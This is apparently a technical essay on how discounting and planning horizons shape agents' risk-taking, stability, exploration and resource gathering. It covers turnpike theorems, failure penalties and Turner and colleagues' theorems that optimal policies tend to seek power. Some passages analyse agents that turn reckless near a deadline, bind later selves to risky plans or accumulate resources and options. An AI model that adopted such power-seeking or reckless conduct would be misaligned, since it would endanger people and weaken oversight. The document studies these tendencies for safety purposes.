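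The reckless phase raises the expected total from 1,000 to about 1,031, but it brings a 50 per cent chance of ruin before the end. Making the hazard rarer doesn't lower the chance of ruin. For any p, the agent starts taking the risk when its chance of surviving to the end while doing so is just above or just below one half, since the number of steps must be whole. With a one-in-a-million hazard, the reckless phase lasts about 693,000 steps, and the chance of ruin is again about 50 per cent. The chance of ruin does depend on how much the risky action gives. If it gives 1.1 instead of 2, the chance is about 9 per cent, and if it gives 10, about 90 per cent.

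Ruin at the last step doesn't reduce the agent's total reward, because there are no later rewards to lose. It may seriously harm other people if the damage outlasts the task. A designer can account for some of that harm in the reward function by adding a final reward for finishing intact. A final reward of 50 shortens the reckless phase to 41 steps, and one above 100 removes it.

If the agent can't see how much time is left and must take the same action at every step, it plays safe throughout when the task lasts at least 160 steps. Otherwise, it takes the risk throughout. A random end date also removes the final phase if the task has the same small chance of ending after every step, because the expected time left never shrinks. This is the same as discounting, so the agent plays safe at every step if the average task is longer than 101 steps.

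### Why the early steps look like an infinite task

For most of the 1,000 steps, the agent behaves as it would if the task never ended. Shapiro (1968), in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*, proved that this holds generally in finite MDPs with discounting. Once the horizon is long enough, any optimal first action is also optimal for the infinite problem. Such results are named after the turnpike, an American toll motorway. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012) traces the name to the shape of the best paths, which resemble a map of a motorway with an entrance and an exit ramp. Most of a long journey is on the motorway, wherever it starts and ends.

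*Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a short proof that when enough steps remain, only actions that are optimal for the infinite problem can be optimal for the finite one. In the infinite problem, every suboptimal action falls short of the best one, and because there are finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest shortfall, Δ. As the number of remaining steps grows, the finite-horizon values converge to the infinite-horizon ones. Once every value is within less than Δ/2 of its limit, the errors are too small to make a suboptimal action better than an optimal one. The reward at the end affects how many steps must remain, but the result holds whatever that reward is.

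The proof also gives a horizon that is long enough, but it is often longer than necessary. In the hazard example with γ = 0.995, taking the risk once and then playing safe is worth 0.99 less than always playing safe. The usual estimate of the error, γ^k times the largest reward divided by 1−γ, drops below half of that difference after 1,336 steps, but the agent plays safe whenever more than 93 steps remain. According to *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes*, the speed at which finite-horizon policies settle depends on the differences between the values of states, which can converge at a different rate from the values themselves.

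The length of the final phase also depends on how close γ is to a switch point, which is about 0.990099 in the hazard example.

| Discount factor | Final steps at which the agent takes the risk |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | all, however long the task |
| 0.9901 | 495 |
| 0.9902 | 265 |
| 0.995 | 93 |
| 0.999 | 73 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 69 |

As the discount factor γ approaches the switch point from above, the reckless phase grows without limit. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows that nearly all finite MDPs have discount factors around which this happens, and warns practitioners who use an estimated γ to decide how far ahead to plan. In *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*, Feinberg and He (2025) correct part of that analysis and suggest shifting γ slightly when calculations are slow. They also prove that for small enough discount factors,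 the required horizon is at most the number of states.

Two of their remarks matter for anyone who tests an agent on short tasks. First, the best first action can match the infinite-horizon one at a short horizon, differ from it at a longer one, and match it permanently only at horizons longer still. So an agent that acts safely with 20 steps left and with 200 may still act unsafely with 100. Second, policies that are equally good on an infinite horizon need not be equally good on a finite one. At exactly γ = 1/1.01, for example, playing safe and taking the risk have the same value over an infinite horizon, but the agent strictly prefers the risk on every finite task.

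Without discounting, the theorem needs an extra condition. Piunovskiy's condition is that the value added by one more step becomes the same for all states as the horizon grows. When this holds, the early actions of a long task are gain-optimal. The hazard example doesn't meet the condition, because an extra step adds 1 for a surviving agent and nothing for a ruined one. Its early actions are gain-optimal anyway, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, the general undiscounted theorem gives no guarantee for problems like this one, where ruin is permanent.

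Piunovskiy also has an example where the pattern fails, with a limited stock of fuel instead of a time limit. Suppose a machine can start a job whenever it has at least two units of fuel. The economical method yields a reward of 2 and uses two units. The wasteful method yields 2.05 and usually uses two units, but one time in ten it uses three. The economical method yields more per unit of fuel (1 against about 0.98). But if the stock is odd, using only the economical method would leave one unit over at the end, so the machine loses nothing by wasting that unit. The best choice is therefore the wasteful method with 1,000,001 units and the economical one with 1,000,000, and it keeps alternating however large the stock is.

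### Reaching or avoiding a state by a distant date

Sometimes the designer knows that a task will be long but not how long. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) compares strategies over all long but finite horizons for an agent whose goal is to reach or avoid a particular state. One strategy overtakes another if its chance of success is strictly higher at every horizon beyond some length.

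In their first example, the agent chooses once between two routes to a target. Route A succeeds with probability 0.11 at every step. Route B succeeds with probability 0.5 at the first step and 0.1 at each later one. Both reach the target eventually with certainty, so both are optimal in the limit. Route B is faster on average (6 steps against about 9), and with a reward for arriving it has the higher value at every discount factor between 0 and 1. But route A is more likely to have reached the target by any deadline of 53 steps or more, because the chance of not having arrived after n steps is 0.89^n on route A and 0.5 × 0.9^(n−1) on route B.

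By then each route has succeeded with a probability of about 99.8 per cent, so route A's lead is tiny. The comparison depends entirely on which route's remaining chance of not having arrived shrinks faster. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that this is typical. When the transition probabilities are drawn at random, some policy with a fixed action in each state overtakes every other policy that uses the same action, or the same random mixture of actions, whenever it returns to a state. The winning policy is the one whose chance of not having arrived shrinks fastest.

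The same results hold when the agent is trying to avoid a state, where they are more troubling. If the target is a disaster and the numbers stay the same, route B carries a 50 per cent chance of disaster at the first step and 10 per cent at each later step, while route A carries 11 per cent at every step. An agent that ranks strategies by overtaking prefers route B, because it gives a higher chance of having avoided the disaster at every horizon of 53 steps or more. Route A is safer at shorter horizons and delays the disaster by three more steps on average. Few people would accept a 50 per cent chance of dying at once in return for slightly better odds of surviving 53 steps, which only 0.2 per cent do.

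There may also be no overtaking-optimal strategy. In another example, an ordinary attempt reaches the target half the time. Once only, the agent can make a special attempt that succeeds three times in four, but if it fails, the next attempt is sure to fail too. Over those two steps, the agent has the same chance of reaching the target as with two ordinary attempts, so the special attempt helps only at the last step, when no attempt follows it. If the end date is known, backward induction shows that the agent should save the special attempt for that step. If the date is unknown, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues show that the agent can improve on every strategy by shifting some of the probability of the special attempt to later steps.

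### A window that moves with the agent

Engineers often avoid the end date by replanning at every step. The controller solves an H-step problem by backward induction, carries out only the first action, and then repeats the process. *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that with discounting, the loss compared with an infinite horizon shrinks exponentially as H grows. It calls the value that the controller assigns to the end of the H steps a critical choice.

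In the undiscounted hazard example, an agent with a 69-step window always plans as if it were in the reckless phase, so it takes the risk at every step until it is ruined. With a 70-step window, it never takes the risk. It plans to start at the next step, but by then the window has moved forward and the end is 70 steps away again. Assigning a value above 100 to being intact at the window's end would make even a one-step window safe.

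The endless postponement is harmless here because the agent keeps putting off the recklessness. In Lattimore and Hutter's growing-reward example, the same mechanism makes the agent wait forever and collect nothing. In both cases, the agent contradicts its earlier plan at every step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this does little damage if the weights on future dates change little from one step to the next. The agent therefore loses little if a discounted sum is cut off far enough ahead.

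### Plans that the agent will not keep

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when people will stick to a plan they are free to reconsider, if everything turns out as they expected. He distinguished between giving a future date more or less weight because of the date itself, as when someone looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and doing so because of how far away it is. Only weights that depend on distance change as time passes, and that change can lead the person to reverse an earlier choice.

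Strotz proved that an agent whose weights depend only on how far away a date is will, in general, keep to its plans only if it discounts at a constant rate. Lattimore and Hutter extend this to agents whose way of discounting changes with age. Such an agent is time-consistent exactly when its weights on the remaining dates always stay in the same proportions. A fixed lifetime meets this condition because every date before the end keeps the same weight as every other, so the agent that turns reckless after 931 steps planned to do so from the start.

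An agent that uses hyperbolic discounting can abandon its own plan as time passes. It gives a reward d days away a weight of 1/(1 + κd), where κ measures impatience. With κ = 0.2, $110 in 31 days is worth 15.3 and $100 in 30 days is worth 14.3, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, which is worth 91.7, so the agent takes the $100. Many people report preferences like these.

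Time-consistent weights can still make an agent's behaviour change with age. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a time-consistent discount function whose effective horizon grows over time. For example, if the reward at step t has weight 1/t², counting from the agent's first step, the effective horizon at step t is about t steps. In the hazard example, this agent takes the risk for its first 100 steps and avoids it afterwards. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which studies agents that learn in very general environments, extends its results from a constant discount factor to other time-consistent weights that shrink fast enough.

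According to Strotz, an agent that foresees its own change of mind can either choose the best plan among those it will actually follow or bind its later self, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. People accept losses to bind themselves in this way. Strotz, for example, took his salary in twelve monthly instalments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought people would bind themselves more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities.

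Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent's later selves as players in a game and solve it by backward induction. In one of their examples, an agent can take a reward that it values at 8, or continue towards a choice between two outcomes that it values at 9 and 5. Its next self will discount differently and pick the outcome that the agent now values at 5. An agent that foresees this takes the 8, while one that doesn't continues and gets 5. If the agent could bind its next self, it would get 9, so it should give up as much as 1 in value for the means to do so. This approach doesn't always give a single answer. In the example of the growing reward, a two-step window allows two stable patterns, in which the agent would stop either at every odd step or at every even step.

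An agent that plays safe may stop doing so if it can bind its later selves to a plan. In the hazard example with a moving window of 200 steps and no discounting, the agent plays safe at every step, and this remains its best choice if it knows that its later selves will play safe too. But its current self would prefer them to take the risk in the last 69 steps of the current window, which would raise its expected total from 200 to about 231. It would give up as much as 31 units of reward to lock in that plan, even though the plan carries a 50 per cent chance of ruin.

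## Does a longer horizon make an agent more cautious?

In the hazard example, a more patient agent is more cautious. With a 1 per cent chance of ruin per use, the agent refuses the risky action at every discount factor above about 0.990. But a small change to the example reverses this result, because patient agents have more to gain from the future as well as more to lose.

### A gamble that patient agents accept

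Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and gets a single chance to gamble. Gambling costs it the current step's reward. With probability 0.1 the gamble brings ruin, and every later reward is 0. Otherwise the agent earns 1.5 per step for ever. Declining is worth 1/(1−γ), and gambling is worth

γ × 0.9 × 1.5/(1−γ) = 1.35γ/(1−γ).

The agent therefore gambles exactly when γ exceeds 1/1.35, or about 0.74, which is an effective horizon of just under four steps.

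An impatient agent declines the gamble mainly because of the reward it would miss now. A patient agent gives that one step little weight, so it compares a 10 per cent chance of losing 1 per step with a 90 per cent chance of gaining 0.5 per step. Both changes last for ever, so a longer horizon magnifies them equally and the expected benefit stays four and a half times as large as the expected loss. Removing the discount factor doesn't change the choice, because the gamble raises the long-run average reward from 1 to 1.35. Gain-optimal and Blackwell-optimal agents therefore take it too, although they would refuse the risky action in the hazard example even at odds of one in a trillion.

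The table shows the highest chance of ruin that an agent accepts in each example.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Chance per step, for a reward of 2 instead of 1 until ruin | Single chance, for a reward of 1.5 instead of 1 for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | any | none |
| 0.75 | 4 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11% | 26% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.0% | 32.7% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 33.3% |

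A longer horizon discourages an agent from taking recurring risks for passing gains, such as skipping a safety check to finish a job sooner. It also encourages the agent to take a single risk for a lasting gain, such as installing an untested upgrade that would speed up all later work. For example, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 turns down a doubled income that carries a 2 per cent chance of ruin at each step, but accepts a 30 per cent chance of immediate ruin for a permanent 50 per cent raise.

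Whether a longer horizon makes an agent more cautious depends more on how long the gain lasts than on how often the risk recurs. Suppose the agent can collect a one-time bonus of 10 at a 10 per cent risk of ruin. The expected loss is 0.1 × γ/(1−γ), which is less than the bonus only if γ is below about 0.990, so agents with longer horizons refuse. Now suppose the agent can take the original gamble up to 20 times in a row, and each success multiplies its reward by 1.5. Each further gamble multiplies the value of the plan by 1.35γ, so an agent with γ above 0.74 takes all 20, even though its chance of surviving them is 12 per cent.

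### How large a penalty for failure must be

A designer who wants more caution can subtract a penalty P from the reward when the agent fails. If the failure comes t steps after the decision that causes it, the penalty counts for only γ^t × P in that decision. A short-sighted agent may therefore ignore even a large penalty if the failure comes long after the decision.

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step by staying safe. It can instead earn 2 per step for 100 steps, then fail with certainty and earn nothing afterwards. With discount factor γ, the safe choice is better only if the penalty for failure exceeds (γ⁻¹⁰⁰ − 2)/(1−γ).

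| Discount factor | Weight of a penalty 100 steps away | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 376,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 3,340 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 73 |
| 0.995 | 0.61 | none |

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that, in a broad class of deterministic systems, a large enough finite penalty for failure makes the optimal policy avoid failure wherever it can. They divide the states that have not yet failed into viable states, from which the agent can avoid failure forever, and doomed states, from which it can't. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop is already in a doomed state. The theorem assumes that the agent always fails within some fixed time T of entering a doomed state.

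The proof compares the best unsafe action with the worst safe one. Let G be the most the agent can collect in doomed states before it fails, and V the lowest value that the best safe policy has from any viable state. An unsafe action is worth at most its immediate reward plus γ(G − γ^T × P). A safe action is worth at least its immediate reward plus γV. The safe action is therefore always better if

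P > [G + d/γ − V]/γ^T,

where d is the highest immediate reward of an unsafe action minus the lowest immediate reward of a safe one. With any such penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state. Each is also the best policy for the original task among those that never fail, so making the penalty larger still costs the agent nothing.

The formula divides by γ^T, so the necessary penalty can be very large when the agent's horizon is much shorter than the time to failure. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalising the earliest event that makes failure inevitable. In the example with the 100-step path, a penalty for entering the path would keep almost its full weight at any of the discount factors in the table. But the designer has to be able to recognise that event, and often doesn't know which states make failure inevitable.

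A longer horizon can also raise the necessary penalty. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot on a shelf that loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge instead, it gains 1 unit per second while falling, then breaks. With a five-second drive to the far end and a one-second fall, the necessary penalty by their formula drops from about 59 at an effective horizon of 0.2 seconds to 4.2 at 1.5 seconds. It then rises towards 6 as the horizon grows, because a longer horizon discounts the losses during the drive less.

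Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of reward per step for as long as it stays safe, and failure ends that loss. The agent will stay safe only if the penalty for failure exceeds the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). With a penalty of 200, an agent with γ = 0.99 stays safe because its horizon is 100 steps, but an agent with γ = 0.999 fails on purpose because its horizon is 1,000 steps.

The same contrast between passing and lasting gains appears when outcomes are random. In the hazard example, the penalty for ruin must exceed 1/(γp) − 1/(1−γ). With p = 0.01, this is about 101 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99, and a more patient agent needs no penalty. To stop the agent from taking the one-off gamble, the penalty must exceed about 24 at γ = 0.9, 340 at γ = 0.99 and 3,490 at γ = 0.999. If a designer finds a penalty large enough to prevent the gamble and later raises γ to improve performance, that penalty may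 no longer be enough.

Penalties are also a poor way to hold an agent to a small but nonzero risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example where the designer lets the agent take a failing action up to 10 per cent of the time. If the penalty is below 10, the agent always takes that action, and if it is above 10, the agent never does. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the action is equally good, including 100 per cent. The theorem also doesn't cover policies that a neural network only approximates. Even so, Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found policies that respected the constraints and outperformed those found by algorithms designed for constrained problems.

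### When a short horizon lets a system drift away

Control engineers study a slower kind of failure, in which a machine gradually departs from its target. They call a system stable if it stays close to the target after a small disturbance and eventually returns to it. A controller that minimises the penalty for deviations can still be unstable if future penalties are discounted.

The note *discounted infinite horizon lqr* (2017) repeats a simple example from Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. A deviation x doubles at each step if left alone. The controller can add any correction u, and each step costs x² + u². The lowest discounted cost from x has the form Px², where

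P = 1 + 4γP/(1+γP),

and the optimal correction multiplies the deviation by 2/(1+γP). The deviation shrinks only if γP is above 1. At the boundary γP = 1, so the equation gives P = 3 and γ = 1/3.

With γ = 0.5, the optimal controller shrinks the deviation by 28 per cent per step. With γ = 0.2, it lets the deviation grow by 38 per cent per step for ever. Each step's cost is then nearly double the previous one, but its weight is only a fifth as large, so the discounted total stays finite. *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees* (Granzotto, 2019) makes the general point that a finite discounted total doesn't prevent costs from growing without limit. The γ = 0.2 controller keeps postponing a correction that would take less effort now, like the agent that postpones a growing chore.

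A simple condition rules this out. Gaitsgory, Grüne and Thatcher (2015), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, derived it for continuous time, and Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilization of strictly dissipative discrete time systems with discounted optimal control*, for separate steps. Let V be the lowest discounted cost from the current state, and suppose V is never more than C times the lowest possible cost of the current step. Under optimal control, V equals the current cost plus γ times the next V, so

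next V = (V − current cost)/γ ≤ V × (1 − 1/C)/γ.

The right-hand side is smaller than V exactly when C < 1/(1−γ). The remaining cost then shrinks at every step, so under mild conditions the state approaches its target. In other words, the effective horizon, counted in steps, must be larger than the total cost of bringing the system back divided by the cost of the current step.

Systems in which deviations must grow before they shrink need a longer horizon. Suppose some control can shrink any deviation at a rate of δ per second, after letting it grow by a factor of at most M. If the cost is the squared deviation, the continuous-time result guarantees stability for any discount rate below 2δ/(M²−1). With δ = 0.1, this guarantee requires an effective horizon longer than 15 seconds if M = 2, and longer than 75 seconds if M = 4.

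These conditions are sufficient but can require a much larger γ than necessary. In a two-dimensional example from the 2017 paper by Gaitsgory and colleagues, the condition holds only for γ above about 0.846, but the system is stable from about 0.312. Postoyan and colleagues show that, for a wide class of nonlinear systems, a γ close enough to 1 brings the state as near to the target as the designer wants, from any bounded range of starting points. Their result requires that the controller can reduce the costs and that the costs can be used to detect whether the state is far from the target.

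A longer horizon can't make up for a cost function that leaves out the danger. Gaitsgory and colleagues consider a deviation that doubles at each step if left alone, with a cost of u² on control effort and no cost on the deviation itself. Without further constraints, doing nothing has zero cost, so it is optimal at every discount factor γ even though the deviation keeps doubling. If a hard limit forbids deviations larger than 1, the controller has to act, and it multiplies the deviation by 1/(2γ) at each step. The system then settles at its target when γ is above ½.

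Stability can also disappear and return as γ rises. *Discounted LQR* (De Brusse, Daafouz et al., 2025) describes a system with two state variables that is stable under optimal control when γ is below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above 0.12. Without control, this system eventually returns to its target. A nearly myopic controller barely interferes with it, but a slightly more far-sighted one makes corrections that lower the cost of the next few steps while driving the state away from the target.

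*A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* (2021) shows that even a stable system may settle in a different place when the discount factor changes. Gaitsgory and colleagues found that, in a simulated chemical reactor, the controller with γ = 0.999 brought the state very close to the best operating point, while those with 0.9 and 0.8 left it visibly further away. Under continual random disturbances, the state may never settle. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (2025) looks for conditions under which the state of such a system keeps returning to the neighbourhood of the target.

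Engineers can make a system stable without relying on a long horizon. Zanon, Gros and Palladino (2021), in *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC*, restrict the controller to stabilising policies. Their method returns the discounted-optimal policy if it is stable and the best stabilising policy otherwise. De Brusse and colleagues construct stable controllers that stay close to the optimal one, and report little loss of performance in their examples. Both methods need the designer to specify what the system should be stable around, which is much easier for a reactor than for an agent with an open-ended task.

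### Trying actions that cannot be undone

When an agent doesn't know the odds, it can learn by trying things, and what it learns is worth more to a patient agent because it can use the knowledge for longer. Suppose an agent earning 1 per step finds an unmarked button. Pressing it forfeits one step's reward. The agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the button brings ruin, a 25 per cent chance that it doubles every later reward and a 65 per cent chance that it does nothing. Pressing is worth γ × (0.25 × 2 + 0.65)/(1−γ), or 1.15γ/(1−γ), and not pressing is worth 1/(1−γ), so the agent presses when γ is above about 0.87.

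If the agent thinks the chance of doubling is only 5 per cent, the expected reward after pressing is 0.95 per step. It therefore never presses the button at any discount factor, and never finds out what it does. That choice is sensible given its beliefs, but if the button would have doubled its reward, the agent forever earns half of what it could.

Some theorists require a learning agent to do better than this by being asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every environment in some broad class, its performance eventually approaches that of the best policy for that environment. Such an agent has to press the button, because pressing is the best policy in one of the environments. It also has to keep pressing, because the class contains an environment where a button that has done nothing a thousand times starts doubling rewards at step one million.

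*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2021) proves that an agent with this guarantee across all computable environments is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The proof assumes, roughly, that the true environment never lets the agent settle at the highest possible reward, where it would have no reason to keep exploring. Exploring less and less often doesn't prevent this outcome if each attempt remains equally dangerous. If each experiment has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the agent, one that experiments only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a 12 per cent chance of surviving its first million steps.

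Requiring an agent to be optimal in every environment makes it reckless. Even a myopic agent would have to try dangerous actions to be sure of finding the highest immediate reward in each one. A patient agent that acts on its beliefs, by contrast, explores only when the expected benefit justifies the risk.

One common reply is to assume that the environment has no traps. Much of the theory of learning concerns regret, which is how much less total reward a learner collects than the best policy would. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) proves a bound on regret that grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero. But the bound is also proportional to the environment's diameter, which is the average time the agent needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the fastest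 policy. If any state is inescapable, the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Boone and Tuynman's learning results rely on a similar assumption.

No algorithm can remove this limitation. Suppose one of two identical buttons doubles all later rewards and the other brings ruin. An agent that presses neither falls behind the best policy by 1 at every step. An agent that presses one risks ruin, because it has no way to learn beforehand which button is safe. So for any agent, at least one arrangement of the buttons makes its expected regret grow in proportion to time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that assuming environments have no traps may have misled researchers about how agents should explore dangerous ones.

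One proposal is to let a mentor, such as a human, do the exploring. The agent hands control to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and otherwise follows the policy that looks best given what it has seen. Its performance has been proven to at least approach the mentor's eventually. This is a weaker guarantee than optimality, since the agent may never discover a good action that the mentor never tries. Safety during exploration also depends on the mentor's judgement.

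Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic agent. It considers the most plausible models of the world, enough to cover a chosen share of its total belief, and picks the policy with the best worst case among them. It won't press the unmarked button at any discount factor, because in at least one plausible model pressing gains nothing. Since such an agent would rarely try anything new, it also defers to a mentor, but less and less often as it learns. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, provided its set of models meets certain conditions.

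This kind of pessimism protects against errors in the agent's model but has no effect on risks the agent understands. If every plausible model gives the one-off gamble a 10 per cent chance of ruin and a 90 per cent chance of a permanent raise, the worst-case expected value is the same as the ordinary one. A pessimistic agent with γ above 0.74 then takes the gamble, just as an ordinary agent with the same γ would.

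## Does a longer horizon make an agent gather more resources?

The one-off gamble attracts patient agents because its gain lasts, and many resources also offer lasting gains. Savings earn interest, fish breed, and a new machine speeds up all later work. Whether an agent gathers these resources depends on how quickly they produce gains and how heavily the agent discounts future rewards.

### When a growing stock is worth keeping

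Suppose an agent owns some grain. Each unit it eats gives a reward of 1, and whatever it leaves grows by 5 per cent per step. Waiting a step multiplies a unit's discounted value by 1.05γ, as it did the penalty for the growing chore, so the optimal policy again switches at γ = 1/1.05, or about 0.952. Below that value, the agent eats everything immediately.

Above the threshold, the agent always does better by waiting one more step, so if the stock can grow without limit and there is no end date, no optimal policy exists, as in Gale's grain economy. The same is true if the agent doesn't discount at all.

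A limit on growth solves this problem. Suppose the stock is fish in a lake, and the owner can catch any number at no cost. If the owner leaves x fish in a lake that can hold K, the stock grows by 0.05x(1 − x/K) per step, which is nearly 5 per cent when fish are scarce and zero when the lake is full. One more fish left in the lake adds 0.05(1 − 2x/K) to the next step's growth. Leaving it pays off if this is more than ρ = (1−γ)/γ, the interest rate that corresponds to γ. The best number to leave is therefore

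x = (K/2) × (1 − ρ/0.05),

or none at all if ρ is 0.05 or more.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Fish left in the lake (share of K) | Lasting catch per step (share of K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | none | none |
| 0.96 | 25 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 30% | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 40% | 1.2% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 49% | 1.25% |

Once the discount factor rises above 1/1.05, the same threshold as for the grain, the owner keeps some fish instead of emptying the lake. A more patient owner keeps a larger stock, but never more than half of K, the level at which the fish multiply fastest.

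*Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) uses this comparison to show that an impatient sole owner may profit from wiping out a species, even with no rival fleets competing for the catch. This can happen if the animals multiply more slowly than money invested elsewhere and the last ones can still be caught at a profit. Blue whales, which breed slowly, are the best-known case.

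The optimal policy can also depend on the initial stock. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser) finds that when benefits aren't proportional to the catch, extinction is optimal at high interest rates only if the stock starts out small. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows that if a species needs some minimum number to survive, an owner who starts with few enough animals does best to catch them all, whatever the discount rate, so patience may not save the species.

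When the agent owns the lake, leaving the fish alone both conserves and accumulates them. An environmentalist might praise the agent with γ = 0.99 for the same behaviour that a hungry neighbour might call hoarding.

The amount of equipment worth buying may have no ceiling like the half-full lake. Suppose an agent can buy any number of machines at the start for 10 each, and the nth machine adds 1/n to the reward at every later step. The nth machine is worth buying if γ/(1−γ) is more than 10n, so the agent buys none at γ = 0.9, 9 at γ = 0.99 and 99 at γ = 0.999. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward ignores the one-time cost and buys every machine on offer. But if machines after the ninth add nothing, no agent with a discount factor below 1 buys more than nine, however patient it is.

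### A measure of power over many goals

These examples assume a known goal. Designers may not know exactly what goal a system will end up with, so some theorists ask what agents with many different goals would have in common. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, measure how useful a state is for goals in general. They draw the reward of each state independently from the same distribution, find the optimal value for each reward function this produces, and take the average. They call the resulting measure POWER:

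POWER(s, γ) = [(1−γ)/γ] × (average optimal value from s − average reward of one state).

The subtraction removes the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an agent could expect from the next step on if it received a random goal on arriving at s and pursued it perfectly.

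Suppose rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A state that leaves the agent no choices then has a POWER of ½. If the agent can move in one step to any of n states and stay there, POWER is the expected maximum of n random draws, which is n/(n+1).

Turner and colleagues compare a state that leads directly to two final states with one where the agent must wait a step before choosing among three. In a final state, the agent stays forever. The state with two options has a POWER of ⅔ at every discount factor. In the other state, the agent gets an average reward of ½ during the wait and ¾ per step afterwards, so its POWER is

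½(1−γ) + ¾γ = ½ + γ/4.

Two options now give an agent POWER of ⅔. Three options later give it more than that only if γ exceeds ⅔, which is an effective horizon of 3 steps. A less patient agent has more POWER with the two immediate options.

As in the distracting-reward example, a longer delay means the agent needs a longer horizon for waiting to give it more POWER. Suppose an agent can choose among 9 final states at once or among 99 after a wait. The larger set gives more POWER only if the effective horizon is above about 50 steps for a 10-step wait, or about 490 steps for a 100-step wait.

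Gathering resources adds less and less to POWER as γ approaches 1. For an agent 10 steps away from the choice among 99 final states, POWER is 0.67 at γ = 0.9, 0.94 at γ = 0.99 and 0.985 at γ = 0.999, compared with 0.99 on arrival. A very patient agent already has almost all the POWER it could gather later. Turner and colleagues prove that in the limit an agent can't expect any action to increase its POWER, though it can still lose POWER.

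When the discount factor γ is near 0, POWER depends on how many states the agent can reach in one step. Turner and colleagues suggest that short-sighted agents might therefore tend to accumulate short-term POWER, and far-sighted agents long-term POWER. In one of their examples, moving to a certain state increases POWER if γ is near 0 and decreases it if γ is near 1. The tendency is uncertain for short-sighted agents because an almost myopic agent gives almost no weight to what it could do with its extra options. At γ = 0, it moves to the state with the highest reward.

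### How often the powerful choice is optimal

POWER measures how well an agent could do on average. To predict behaviour, we also need to know how often the more powerful choice is best. In another example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state where the agent stays forever, and the other leads to a state from which it can move to either of two final states.

Staying gives the same reward R at every step. It is optimal if R is more than a weighted average of the other path's rewards, with weight 1−γ on the state in between and γ on the better final state. With uniform rewards, that average has an expected value of ½(1−γ) + ⅔γ, and the chance that R exceeds a given number is 1 minus that number. The action that keeps a choice open is therefore optimal with probability

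½ + γ/6.

The action that leaves the agent a later choice is optimal for 50 per cent of random goals at γ = 0, 58 per cent at ½, 65 per cent at 0.9 and 67 per cent as γ approaches 1. A longer horizon therefore makes the agent more likely to keep its options open, but most of the increase comes at quite short horizons. Even with no discounting, the action without a choice is optimal for a third of random goals.

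An action can give more POWER than another and still be optimal less often, as Turner and colleagues show with an example at γ = 0.12. The same thing happens in the previous example if we delay the choice by one step and draw rewards from a distribution that favours high values (the chance of a reward below x is x²). Staying is then optimal for about 51 per cent of reward functions at γ = 0.12, although it gives less POWER.

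This happens because an agent that stays gets a single random reward repeatedly, while an agent on the other path gets a mixture of several. With this distribution, a single draw is usually above the mean. Staying is therefore the better choice slightly more often, but when it is worse, the difference is larger. Once γ is above about 0.43, the choice between final states matters enough that the other path is better more often.

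Even with a long horizon, the choice that gives an agent more POWER can be optimal less often. Suppose an agent can go to B or C. From B it can move to C, and from C it can move to D. It can also stay at any of the three. Near γ = 1, B gives more POWER than C because the agent can reach all three places from B. But an agent that prefers C or D goes straight to C, so going to C is optimal twice as often as going to B.

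### What the theorems prove at each discount factor

Turner and colleagues prove several results about when agents tend to seek POWER, and each result covers a different range of discount factors.

| Claim | Discounting | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An action that keeps more options open gives at least as much POWER and is optimal at least as often | any γ | proved |
| Access to more long-run outcomes gives more POWER | γ close enough to 1 | proved |
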